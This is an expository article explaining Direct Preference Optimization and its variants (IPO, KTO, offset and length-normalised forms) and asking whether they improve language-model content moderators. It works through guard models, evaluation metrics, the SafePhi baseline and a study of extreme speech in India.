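# Direct Preference Optimization and whether it makes language models better moderators

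## What language-model moderators do and how they are judged

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same input, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Developers have mostly used DPO to shape how chatbots answer. Researchers have also tried it on content moderation, which means deciding whether a post or a chatbot exchange breaks a rule, explaining the decision, and writing to the person responsible. A large language model that does any of these tasks is an LLM moderator.

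Platforms are giving such models more of the work. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors for enforcement. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the newer tools as built on large language models. In November, Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) relayed complaints from Meta staff that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 percent more violations. Both accounts could be true, because a system can improve on average while getting worse at hard cases. The test results also depend heavily on who decided what counts as a mistake.

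### One post, three jobs

A hypothetical post on a town's community page reads, "Three more families from over the border on our street. Count your bicycles." The page has a rule against demeaning people because of where they come from. The post contains no slur or outright accusation.

The moderator's verdict is its decision on the item. Here it might be "unsafe", with the category "hate". Some moderators can give more than two verdicts. The models in Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), for example, can also answer "controversial", which would fit the bicycle post.

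Explaining a verdict is a separate task from reaching one. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers asked models for two or three sentences naming the element of the post that triggered the decision and the rule it violated, plus word-for-word quotations from the policy. For the invented post, a good explanation would point to the bicycles and state the implied accusation of theft. The researchers asked for the explanation after the model had given its verdict, so a fluent explanation does not prove that the verdict rested on those reasons, though it can still help a human reviewer. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports that models may be inconsistent in their final verdicts but good at identifying the problematic passage and the relevant clause.

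After the verdict, somebody has to write to the author of the remark. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) had language models act as moderators and write these messages in a neutral, empathetic or authoritative style. An empathetic message about the bicycles might describe how the remark reads to the new neighbours, while an authoritative one might warn of a suspension. Both fit the same correct verdict, and dataset labels don't show which is better.

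### Guard models

Suppose the same person pastes the post into a chatbot and asks for ten more like it. The LLM moderator that checks this exchange is a guard model. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) describes the setup formally. The chatbot produces an answer *y* to a prompt *x* with probability *p(y|x)*, and the guard assigns a safety label *s* with probability *p(s|x,y)*. The user sees *y* if *s* is 1 and a fixed refusal if *s* is 0. Every exchange requires a full run of both models.

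Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, the paper that introduced Meta's guard model of that name, objected to reusing social-platform moderation tools because they enforced one fixed policy and did not distinguish the user's text from the chatbot's. In the example, the request for ten more posts is unsafe but a refusal from the chatbot is safe, so the guard must return a different verdict on each. Platforms and chatbots also differ in when people are involved. Meta says that people will keep a key role in decisions such as appeals against disabled accounts. In generative AI systems, no human applies the policy when the text appears, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025).

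Most guard models give only a verdict. According to a survey table in *TRACE* (2026), the Llama Guard, ShieldGemma (Google) and Qwen3Guard families give no explanation, while YuFeng-XGuard and a guard based on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS do.

### Training on labels

The standard way to make a moderator is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce correct outputs its developers supply. For their training data, Inan and colleagues took opening prompts from a dataset of human preferences about chatbot answers and replaced the answers with new ones from a Llama model. In-house experts then labelled the 13,997 prompts and answers as safe or unsafe and gave each a category. The training used no preferences between answers.

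A label becomes a short target text, such as "unsafe" followed on the next line by a category code. Training minimises

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *x* is the policy together with the text to judge, and *y* is the target, taken one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The loss falls as the model puts more probability on the right next token. Since the probabilities of all possible tokens add up to one, pushing "unsafe" up also pushes "safe" down.

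The balance of safe and unsafe examples in the training data also affects a moderator's verdicts. When the Qwen3Guard team doubled the proportion of safe examples in a balanced training set, the model changed its verdict on some borderline items from unsafe to safe.

### Scoring the verdicts

If 10 of 100 posts break a rule and a moderator flags 12 posts, 6 of them correctly, its precision on the unsafe class (the share of flagged posts that break the rule) is 6/12, or 0.50. Its recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that it flags) is 6/10, or 0.60. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.55. The moderator passes the other 88 posts, and 84 of them are among the 90 safe ones, so its F1 on the safe class is 0.94. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, 0.74.

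This moderator is 90 percent accurate. A program that passed every post would be too, but its F1 on the unsafe class would be zero and its macro-F1 0.47. A similar gap appeared in OffensEval, a real competition described in *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (2019), where entrants had to detect offensive tweets in a dataset called OLID. According to *Duluth at SemEval-2019 Task 6* (2020), always guessing the most common class gave an accuracy of 0.72 but a macro-F1 of only 0.42, while the best system had a macro-F1 of 0.83.

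A moderation model can have low recall because it is weak or because the test applies different rules from its own. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (2026) reports that three Llama Guard models caught only 48 to 51 percent of unsafe prompts from education. The missed prompts included requests for help cheating on tests. None of the original Llama Guard's six risk categories covers cheating, so part of that failure is a difference in policy.

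All these scores treat the label as the truth, and labels come from people who may not agree. One annotator will read the bicycle post as a slur on immigrants and another as a feeble joke. The usual measure of such agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, defined as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where *D_o* is the disagreement observed and *D_e* the disagreement to expect if chance had produced the answers. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, works through a case in which two observers mark ten items as 0 or 1 and agree on six. That sounds respectable. But 14 of their 20 marks are zeros, so two marks drawn at random would differ only 44 percent of the time, and the observers differed 40 percent of the time. Alpha is 0.095, barely better than chance. Social scientists commonly want 0.8 before they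 rely on such data. Alpha measures consistency and nothing else: annotators who share a blind spot will agree very well. Whether a moderator should learn one answer at all where evaluators persistently disagree is a further problem.

### SafePhi, a supervised baseline

Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, built a moderator with SFT and no preference pairs, which makes it a useful comparison for DPO. They merged ten published datasets of human-labelled text, converted every category to safe or unsafe, and kept a tenth of the roughly 263,000 items for testing. They then fine-tuned Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, on the rest for about one pass and named the result SafePhi. The paper compares SafePhi with three existing moderators by macro-F1 score.

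| Test set | SafePhi | OpenAI's moderator | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of the ten merged datasets | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| HateCheck | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| TweetEval, hate | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| TweetEval, offensive | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| OLID | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

SafePhi has a clear lead on the test set that resembles its training data. On HateCheck, a suite of targeted test cases for hate speech detectors, it leads Llama Guard by one point. On the tweets, it scores below both OpenAI's moderator and Llama Guard, and about the same as ShieldGemma. Machlovi and colleagues think that having several policies in one prompt hurt ShieldGemma's performance.

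TweetEval took its "offensive" tweets from OffensEval, which used OLID, so the last two rows are nearly the same result counted twice. The hate tweets are hard to classify. In *TweetEval*, Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2020) trained a model on that task's own training data, and its macro-F1 fell from about 78 percent in validation to 52 percent on the test set because the two sets of tweets came from different periods. SafePhi's 0.53 is therefore not a bad score in itself, but Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderator scored at least 12 points higher on the same tweets.

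The merged test set also favoured SafePhi for reasons that have little to do with moderating well. One source dataset coded protest tweets for the use of force, and Machlovi and colleagues mapped "force" to unsafe, so a tweet reporting tear gas at a demonstration counts as unsafe. Llama Guard classified it as safe and was marked wrong, whereas SafePhi had been trained on data labelled this way.

The make-up of the data matters even more. All 48,823 training items from one source, a collection of Reddit comments labelled for emotion, count as safe, and 98 percent of the items from a corpus of slurs count as unsafe. A rule that gave every item the more common label in its source dataset, ignoring what the text meant, would reach a macro-F1 of about 0.81 on the training counts that Machlovi and colleagues publish. That is above both OpenAI's moderator and Llama Guard. Fine-tuning gave SafePhi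 a chance to learn the style of each of the ten sources, which the other moderators did not have, but the scores do not show that it classifies items by source.

The established moderators outperformed SafePhi on GPT-HateCheck, a test set generated by a language model, until Machlovi and colleagues fine-tuned SafePhi on a tenth of that set, after which it matched them. *AEGIS* (2024) similarly found that OpenAI's moderator did better on OpenAI's own test set and struggled on two others. Gains on data like a model's training data are therefore easy to get and are weak evidence of better moderation, whether they come from DPO or SFT.

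### Where preference pairs come from

A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same input, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The marks can come from different sources.

Preference pairs can come from an evaluator, who might read two replies to the author of the bicycle post and pick the one more likely to change the author's mind. They can also come from existing labels, without anyone comparing outputs. For each item in the dataset, a researcher's script might mark the correct label, such as "unsafe", as chosen and the other label, "safe", as rejected. A third source is an LLM judge, a language model that picks the better of two outputs. If the judge learned from human comparisons, evaluators' preferences reach the moderator indirectly.

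The human judgement in a preference pair depends on how the pair was made. A pair built from a correct label contains no more human judgement than the label. If DPO on such pairs beats SFT on the same labels, the improvement comes from the training method or from the wrong answers included in the pairs. When an evaluator chooses between two explanations that both reach the right verdict, the pair records a judgement that the safe/unsafe label cannot express.

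It also matters what the preferences were about. General-purpose chat models have usually been through preference training on comparisons between answers to users' questions. This teaches a model which answers people like, but does not by itself teach it which jokes about foreigners a platform allows. Anyone can turn such a model into a moderator by putting the rules in its prompt, and *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audits four of these models beside four purpose-built moderation systems. Preference training for moderation instead uses pairs of verdicts, explanations or replies. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) lists one guard model trained this way, using SFT and DPO, to reason before it gives a verdict.

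Whether preference training makes better moderators involves two questions. The first is whether DPO helps as a method, which a study can isolate by comparing DPO with SFT on the same labels. The second is whether evaluators' preferences add anything that ordinary labels do not, which a study can isolate by keeping the method fixed and changing where the preference pairs come from. A study that compares an untrained model with one trained with DPO on evaluators' choices changes both the method and the data, so a gain could come from either.

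## How Direct Preference Optimization works

DPO is a simpler version of an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it in *Direct Preference Optimization* by rearranging equations that RLHF already used. DPO's beta parameter, its reference model and some of its faults come from RLHF.

### Reward models and reinforcement learning

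RLHF usually starts with a model already trained with SFT. The model writes two outputs for the same input, and an evaluator picks one. For the bicycle post, the outputs might be an empathetic reply to its author and an authoritative one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher numerical scores to outputs that evaluators tend to choose.

A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the numbers to the choices:

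$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that an evaluator prefers output *y_1* to output *y_2* for the input *x*. The reward of an output is *r(x,y)*, and the logistic function *σ* turns any number into a probability. If two outputs have equal rewards, the predicted probability is 50 percent. If the reward of *y_1* is higher by 1, the probability is 73 percent, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 88 percent. The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to the reward of every possible reply to the bicycle post would not change it. To fit the reward model, developers minimise −log *σ*(*r(x,y_c)* − *r(x,y_r)*) over all the preference pairs, where *y_c* is the chosen output and *y_r* the rejected one.

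Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model towards higher scores. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here *π* is the model in training and *π_ref* is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over inputs and the outputs that *π* generates. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(*π*/*π_ref*) over those same outputs. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. Beta (*β*) sets the strength of the penalty for that divergence. The objective includes this penalty because a reward model is accurate only for outputs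 like those it was trained on, and because without the penalty the language model may collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers.

This process takes a lot of computation and careful tuning. In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) point out that the reward model is usually as large as the language model, and that reinforcement learning is very sensitive to its settings. The language model also has to keep generating new text throughout training.

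### From the reward to the loss

Rafailov and colleagues began with a known result: the RLHF objective has an exact solution. For a single input, writing out the penalty and dividing by −*β* turns the maximisation into

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right]$$

Now define a new distribution, which takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward:

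$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The normalising term *Z(x)* makes the probabilities add up to one. With these definitions, the quantity to minimise becomes KL(*π* ‖ *π\**) − log *Z(x)*. Because *Z(x)* does not depend on *π*, only the KL divergence needs to be minimised. Its minimum is zero, which it reaches only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible model is *π\**.

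Suppose the model could write only two replies to the bicycle post, an empathetic one with a reward of 1 and an authoritative one with a reward of 0. The reference model writes the empathetic reply 20 percent of the time. A smaller beta lets the best model move further from the reference model. The best model writes the empathetic reply 40 percent of the time when beta is 1, 65 percent when beta is 0.5, and 99.98 percent when beta is 0.1.

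A real model could write an astronomical number of replies, and *Z(x)* is a sum over all of them, so nobody can compute *π\** this way. Rafailov and colleagues ran the equation backwards instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The term *β* log *Z(x)* is still there, but it depends only on the input. Both outputs in a pair answer the same input, so they share this term, and it cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards. In the two-reply example with *β* at 1, log *Z(x)* is 0.30. The empathetic reply's reward of 1 is 0.70 + 0.30, and the authoritative reply's reward of 0 is −0.30 + 0.30. Without the shared 0.30, the difference is still 1.

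What remains is a formula for evaluators' choices that contains no reward model, only the best language model and the reference model. DPO puts the model in training, *π_θ*, in place of the unknown best one, and adjusts its weights *θ* to make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_c) - \beta\,\Delta(y_r)\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

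The average runs over the dataset *D* of preference pairs. The log ratio *Δ(y)* measures how much more or less likely an output has become since training began. Multiplying it by beta gives the output's implicit reward. The expression inside *σ* is the margin, the implicit reward of the chosen output minus that of the rejected one.

The loss uses four numbers per pair, the log-probability of each output under the model being trained and under the reference model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, notes that developers can compute the reference model's two numbers in advance to avoid keeping a second model in memory. The loss fits in a few lines of code.

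*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) restates the conditions under which DPO and RLHF share the same best model. The Bradley-Terry formula must fit the preferences perfectly, and the reward model must be the optimal one. Finite datasets of real choices guarantee neither condition.

### One pair worked through

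The nat is the natural unit for changes in log-probability. A gain of 1 nat multiplies a probability by about 2.72, and a loss of 1 nat divides it by the same factor. The table follows one preference pair with beta at 0.1, the default in the 2023 paper. The weight in the last column comes from the gradient, the direction in which training moves the model.

| Change in chosen output (nats) | Change in rejected output (nats) | Margin | Loss | Weight |
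|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |

Before training, the model and its reference are identical, so the margin is zero. In the second row, the chosen output gains 2 nats and the rejected one loses 3, as one would expect from preference training. Multiplying the 5-nat gap by 0.1 gives a margin of 0.5, and the loss, −log *σ*(0.5), is about 0.474.

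The third row has the same gap and the same loss, but the chosen output's log-probability has fallen by 1 nat, making it only 37 percent as likely as before. The gap is the same because the rejected output's log-probability has fallen much further. The DPO loss does not distinguish these two results. SFT avoids this problem because its loss falls only when the correct output becomes more likely.

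The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where *m* is the margin. Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket amounts to a push up on the chosen output and a push down on the rejected one. The weight *σ*(−*m*) sets the strength of both pushes. It is above one half for pairs that the implicit rewards order wrongly, as in the last row, and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

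### When the chosen output becomes less likely

In real training runs, the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen outputs often both fall, as in the third row. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that it also happens on test data.

If DPO lowers the probability of both the chosen and rejected outputs, other outputs must become more likely. These may be harmless variants of the chosen output, such as "yes" in place of "Yes", but they can also be its opposite. Razin and colleagues had small models say in one token whether they agreed with a statement, then used DPO on a single prompt to favour "No" over "Never". In OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained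 most. This can therefore happen even with short outputs, such as a moderator's one-word verdict.

Similarity between the chosen and rejected outputs causes this displacement. A model stores each token as a list of numbers that defines a direction in space, and DPO pushes the model along the difference between the chosen and rejected directions. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the two point roughly the same way, so pushing the model away from "Never" also makes "No" less likely. Tokens that lie along the difference become more likely, and "Yes" can be one of them. For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues compute a similarity score from the model's internal representations. This score predicted which pairs would cause displacement, but the number of edits needed to turn one output into the other did not.

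Their second experiment, which is closer to moderation, aimed to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers per request, and an LLM judge marked refusals as better than compliance. The models were already fairly safe, so for over 70 percent of the requests both answers were refusals, and a reward model decided which refusal was better. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests instead fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma.

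Keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the least similar outputs fixed the problem and raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term to the loss is a more common remedy. The term penalises any fall in the chosen output's probability, so the second and third rows of the table have different losses. This also prevented the drop, but refusals rose less than with filtering.

Only evaluators can supply some of the preference pairs used for moderation, such as two explanations that both call the bicycle post unsafe but differ in how well they argue it. These pairs resemble two refusals that differ in wording. Razin and colleagues did not train moderators, but their result suggests that plain DPO on such pairs could make the model less likely to give the verdict that both explanations share. Pairing a correct verdict with an incorrect one should carry less of this risk. However, DPO has improved many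 chat models, which suggests that displacement is often harmless, and Lambert writes that its exact impact in practice is not well known.

### Learning from a fixed set of pairs

RLHF scores new outputs throughout training, whereas the original form of DPO learns from pairs of outputs collected beforehand, often from a different model. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single DPO training step makes an output more likely if its true win rate, in the pairs where it appears, is higher than the win rate the model currently implies. An output that wins 70 percent of its comparisons should thus become less likely if the model implies 80 percent.

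DPO provides no preference signal for outputs missing from the data, though their probabilities can still change because all outputs depend on the same network weights. If a moderator model is trained on explanations that an older model wrote, DPO cannot directly correct mistakes that only the new model makes.

A related worry is over-optimization, in which the training objective keeps improving while the outputs get worse. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues wondered whether a slight late decline in one of their runs was an example. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes training several models on separate parts of the data and favouring the outputs on which they agree. Its guarantee needs data that cover one good model's outputs, while the guarantees for DPO need data that cover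 the outputs of every model training might reach. The proof assumes a simplified model that can set each output's probability separately, which real language models cannot do.

Developers can also make DPO less dependent on old data by sampling new outputs from the current model during training and having a reward model or LLM judge compare them. This brings back some of the computation that DPO removed.

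### Unanimous preferences and IPO

Beta is supposed to keep the trained model near the reference model, but how well it does so depends on how divided the evaluators are. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, give the ratio of the two outputs' probabilities in the ideal DPO model:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

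Here *γ* is the true probability that an evaluator prefers *y_c*. If evaluators are evenly split, the ratio stays the same as in the reference model. With a beta of 0.1, a 60 percent majority multiplies the ratio by about 58, and an 80 percent majority multiplies it by about a million. If evaluators are unanimous, the ratio becomes infinite for any value of beta.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found that DPO is prone to overfitting in practice because small samples look unanimous. If 80 percent of all evaluators would choose the empathetic reply but the dataset holds only one person's choice, the observed preference is 100 percent, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit. Pairs that a script builds from correct labels are unanimous by design. RLHF suffers less because its reward model never fits the data perfectly, so the rewards never become infinite. DPO lacks this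 accidental protection because it has no separate reward model, although stopping training early helps.

Their repair is identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one:

$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

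With beta at 0.1, the IPO loss is lowest when the gap between the two log ratios is exactly 5 nats, and a wider gap increases it. Both successful rows of the table have this gap, so their IPO loss is zero, even though the chosen output became less likely in one of them. IPO limits how far the model moves but does not prevent displacement, which Razin and colleagues observed with IPO as well.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO for setting the same target gap between the preferred and rejected explanations in every pair, whether the preferred one is barely better or obviously better. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed IPO's advantage only on simple artificial choice problems, not on language models.

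### Wrong pairs, close pairs and ties

Evaluators make mistakes and disagree, and DPO's weighting can make the resulting errors more harmful. Suppose an evaluator clicks the wrong reply, but the model ranks the two correctly. The model's ranking then contradicts the label, so the pair gets a high weight. If the margin is −3, the weight is 0.95, close to its maximum. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) lists several variants that try to detect such pairs, correct them or reduce their influence.

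Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), named after the psychologists whose work on gains and losses inspired it, deals with noise and also does away with pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train on single outputs that carry a mark of desirable or undesirable. For a desirable output, the loss is

$$\lambda_D\Big(1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - z_0)\big)\Big)$$

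where *z_0* is a baseline, an estimate of how far the whole model has moved from the reference. For an undesirable output the sign inside *σ* flips and a separate weight, *λ_U*, applies. An example that the model finds extremely easy or extremely hard has almost no influence. When the quantity inside *σ* is −3, the example has less than a fifth of the influence of a borderline one, whereas in DPO a margin of −3 brings nearly the full weight.

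This protects against wrong labels, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may also ignore examples that are hard but correctly labelled. In moderation, those could be the valuable ones, such as a post that demeans people without using a slur. The separate weights suit moderation because rule-breaking posts are rare and some errors are more serious than others. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest weighting undesirable outputs more heavily in tasks such as preventing toxicity.

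In tests by KTO's developers on general chat data, KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it still outperformed DPO after they discarded up to 90 percent of the desirable examples. Learning what people like therefore does not always require comparisons between responses.

DPO also ignores how much better the chosen output is. The chosen explanation of the bicycle verdict might be only slightly clearer than the rejected one, or the rejected one might invent a rule that the policy does not contain. Plain DPO treats both cases alike. Amini and colleagues subtract an offset from the margin before computing the loss, and the offset grows with the difference between the two outputs' quality scores. With a margin of 0.5 and an offset of 0.5, the loss is 0.693, the same as before training, so training still pushes the model to widen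 the margin. On tasks that steered text towards positive sentiment or away from toxicity, their version more often achieved the best trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model. The method needs scores as well as choices, so evaluators must also rate the outputs or a classifier must score them.

DPO has no way to represent two outputs as equally good. Developers commonly discard such pairs, as Meta's Llama 3 team did with pairs of similar answers. Chen and colleagues tested keeping them for translation and summarisation. Adding near-ties to plain DPO made the results worse, although the trained models stayed closer to the reference model. They then replaced the Bradley-Terry formula with two older extensions that assign a probability to ties. With their settings, two equally good outputs tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. These versions could train on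 tied pairs without the loss of quality, so a dataset can include cases where evaluators saw no difference between two replies.

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that when preferences directly contradict each other, the ideal DPO model can be more likely to write the reply that the minority chose. For example, if 60 percent of choices favour one reply and beta is 0.1, the trained model will still write the minority's choice more often if the reference model was more than about 58 times as likely to write it.

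### Length bias

Preference training tends to make answers longer, partly because of the data and partly because of the loss. Lambert notes that strong models such as GPT-4, which often act as judges, have a known bias towards long answers. Rafailov and colleagues encountered this bias when they used GPT-4 to compare summaries from DPO and PPO. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 47 percent of the time with a simple prompt and 54 percent with a prompt that also asked for concision, while human evaluators preferred them 58 percent of the time.

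In the DPO loss, an output's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If each token gains 0.05 nats, a 20-token explanation gains 1 nat and a 60-token explanation gains 3. A long chosen output can open the same margin as a short one with smaller changes to each token's log-probability. Skipping SFT makes this length problem worse. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that models trained with DPO alone tended to ramble and invent whole conversations.

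One remedy is to divide each log ratio by the number of tokens in the output. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *GroupDPO*, use this version together with an SFT term on the chosen output:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right) - \frac{\alpha}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$$

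The bars denote length in tokens, and *α* sets the strength of the SFT term. Because the ratios are now averages, beta has to be much larger, and Leng and colleagues tried values from 2 to 15. Beta values from different papers may therefore not be comparable. Dividing by length does not remove a judge's preference for long answers from the data, so a moderator trained on such judgements could still learn to pad its explanations.

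### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three writing tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. None involved moderation.

The first task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier created the preference pairs, so the true reward was known. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO had access to the classifier. In the second task, summarising Reddit posts, the pairs came from human evaluators. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, against 57 percent for PPO at its best. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures were 36 and 26 percent. The third task was answering questions from a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. DPO was the only computationally efficient method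 whose answers beat those the evaluators had chosen.

The paper also tested SFT on the chosen outputs alone, which separates the effect of DPO from that of good examples. On the Reddit summaries, SFT alone did not significantly improve on the starting model, so the comparison with rejected outputs mattered. On a mix of chat datasets, however, Ethayarajh and colleagues found virtually no gain from DPO or similar methods over SFT alone for models of up to 7 billion parameters. The benefit of DPO over SFT evidently depends on the task, the model and the data, so success with summaries is a poor guide to how well DPO will work for verdicts.

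### DPO in training practice

Developers took a few months to find suitable data and learning rates, which were unexpectedly low, and DPO then spread quickly. Lambert traces its popularity to Zephyr, a chat model from October 2023, and lists Llama 3, Nvidia's Nemotron 4 and the open Tülu models among the later models trained with it. Two open models from 2025, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, were also trained on preference pairs.

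For both models, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen answers and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones, whereas the original idea was to ask people which answers they preferred. According to delta learning, the theory behind this approach, the difference in quality between the two answers matters more than which models wrote them. In most of the popular datasets, a strong language model picks the better answer, so human preferences influence the trained model only indirectly, if at all.

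Several studies that compared DPO with reinforcement learning on the same data found DPO slightly behind. Developers train reasoning models mainly with reinforcement learning, and Lambert expects the success of those models to renew investment in using it for preference training too. He still recommends that most practitioners start with DPO or a close variant on synthetic preference pairs, and he thinks the starting model and the data matter far more than the choice of algorithm.

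Recent work has kept the basic loss and changed other parts of training. Leng and colleagues trained models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on groups of good and bad answers to each prompt. Training on groups consistently worked better than training on single pairs, and the SFT term was critical for stability.

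## Training on right and wrong labels: extreme speech in India

The simplest preference pairs for moderation consist of a right label and a wrong one. Mahajan and Rangaswamy (2025), in *Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs*, used such pairs to train a moderator on social media posts from India. DPO did not improve the moderator, whose macro-F1 fell from 69.52 percent after SFT to 68.40 percent after DPO.

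### The posts and their labels

The posts come from an earlier project, *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2022), in which fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya collected extreme posts that they came across and sorted them into three classes. Derogatory speech is uncivil about a group or an institution of power, and usually warrants moderation short of removal. Exclusionary speech calls for or implies the exclusion of a vulnerable group. Dangerous speech has a reasonable chance of triggering harm, such as deportation. One of the five conditions for dangerous speech is that the speaker has a lot of influence over the audience, which may not be clear from the text of a post.

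The dataset contains no neutral posts, so a model has to distinguish degrees of hostility. The bicycle post could be derogatory or exclusionary, depending on whether a reader takes it as an insult or as a hint that the families should leave.

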